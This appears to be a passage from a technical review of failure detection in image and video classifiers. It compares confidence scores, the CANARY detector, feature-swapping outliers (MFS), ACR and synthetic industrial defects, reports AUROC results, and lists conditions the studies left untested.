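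None of these experiments tests synthetic outliers directly. Li and colleagues leave outlier exposure and OpenMix to future work. The joint test of ACR used one score, but the HMDB51 results suggest that ACR might benefit from a second score. On the ordinary network, energy was better than MSP at detecting unknown clips but worse at detecting errors, so a system could use energy to detect unknown clips and MSP to detect errors.

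### Errors made with high confidence

Shin and Kim give a geometric reason why some errors have a high MSP and escape rejection. The ViT-B/16 network describes each image with 768 features, which MSP reduces to one number. Around any given image, small moves in feature space change that number along only one direction and leave it almost unchanged along the 767 directions perpendicular to it. An image can therefore have quite unusual features and still receive a confident prediction.

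Their detector, CANARY, looks for unusual features in four steps and needs no retraining:

1. It removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, since MSP already reflects much of the information there.
2. It measures the distance from what remains of a new image's features to the 100th nearest training example of the predicted class.
3. It converts this distance and the MSP into percentiles among correctly classified validation images.
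4. It adds the logarithms of the two percentiles, with a weight of 0.70 to 0.95 on MSP depending on the network.

Shin and Kim tested five networks, each on 77 kinds of altered or unusual images. CANARY matched or improved the excess AURC of MSP in 382 of the 385 cases, but often by very little. The average excess AURC fell only from 58.2 to 57.8 on ViT-B/16, but from 87.5 to 78.0 on EfficientNet-B4, where MSP ranked errors less well. They compared CANARY only with other scores for already trained networks, so their results don't show whether it would add anything to ACR or OpenMix.

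CANARY can't detect an error if the image looks typical of the wrong class in every respect. For example, if a person pushing a bicycle has exactly the features of an ordinary pedestrian, CANARY has nothing unusual to measure. Training with MFS's swapped features probably has the same limit, because it teaches the classifier to make uncertain predictions for odd combinations of features, and this image has none. To separate such cases, a classifier would need features that capture the difference, or data from another modality.

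### Do synthetic failures resemble real ones?

Liu and colleagues don't claim that MFS fully reproduces real failures, because they consider doing so intractable. They also don't compare swapped features with the features of clips that the network gets wrong.

In *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers*, Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to find damage on reusable industrial containers. They trained it on real images of undamaged containers and artificial images of damaged ones, made by blending textures into patches of the undamaged images. They also tested the method on MVTec AD, a standard benchmark for defect detection.

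| Test on real defects | AUROC, synthetic defects only | AUROC, 10% of the real defects |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark textures | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| Benchmark objects | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Real containers | 0.70 | 0.88 |

Artificial defects worked as well as real ones on the benchmark textures but far worse on the containers, where adding 5% of the real defects to the training data raised AUROC from 0.70 to 0.81.

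Wahyudi and colleagues also measured how realistic the artificial defects were in feature space. They took the angle between the average change in features from sound containers to containers with real damage and the average change caused by artificial damage. An angle of 0° means both kinds of damage change the features in the same direction, and 90° means the changes are unrelated. The angle was 42° for the benchmark textures, 65° for the objects and 73° for the containers. Two halves of the real container defects differed by only 23°. AUROC fell as the angle grew, although three groups are too few to establish a rule.

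Yet unrealistic defects were useful in other methods. Three detectors that learn what undamaged containers look like, and use artificial defects only to aid training, reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90 with defects shaped by a standard noise pattern. The simple classifier reached 0.65 with the same kind of noise. Wahyudi and colleagues conclude that, for the three detectors, artificial defects apparently only need to differ from undamaged examples. Trying to match the size and position of real defects brought no advantage, and it made one detector fail (AUROC 0.42) because the altered areas were too small.

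The comparison with MFS is indirect because the simple classifier learned from defects made in images rather than in features, and its task was to find damage, not its own mistakes. Two of the three successful detectors do alter features, one by adding noise and the other by replacing feature codes within a patch. ACR has something in common with both approaches. It explicitly labels its outliers, as the simple classifier does, but it also learns from ordinary clips and never has to report the outlier class.

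The angle measurement would be easy to repeat for MFS, by comparing the average change that a swap causes with the average difference between wrongly and correctly classified clips of the same class. One reason to expect a large angle is that, averaged over its random positions, a swap pulls each video feature towards the clip's average flow feature, and each flow feature towards the average video feature. This pull doesn't depend on which class the clip might be mistaken for, whereas a real error presumably moves towards the class that the network wrongly chooses. A large angle would suggest that MFS teaches the network to be cautious about unusual features in general rather than to recognise realistic mistakes.

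### Untested conditions

Liu and colleagues did not test attacks aimed at the detector. An attacker could alter an input so that the classifier gives a wrong answer with high confidence, and rejection by MSP would then fail. There is no particular reason to expect training on random swaps to prevent this, because an attacker would search for changes that the training missed.

The MFS experiments also did not include text, and the paper names text combined with medical images as a case that needs further study. MFS can exchange any two lists of numbers, but experiments are needed to show whether swapped text and image features make useful outliers. The paper gives medical diagnosis as one reason for studying failure detection, but all of its results are on actions, street scenes and household objects.

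The tests also omit several failures used to justify MFS, such as lost audio and out-of-step streams. They don't include modalities taken from different clips either, such as the video of someone running paired with the optical flow of someone sitting down. On such mismatched pairs, confidence should fall well below its level for the original clips, and the size of the drop would measure how well ACR recognises the conflicts it is meant to catch.
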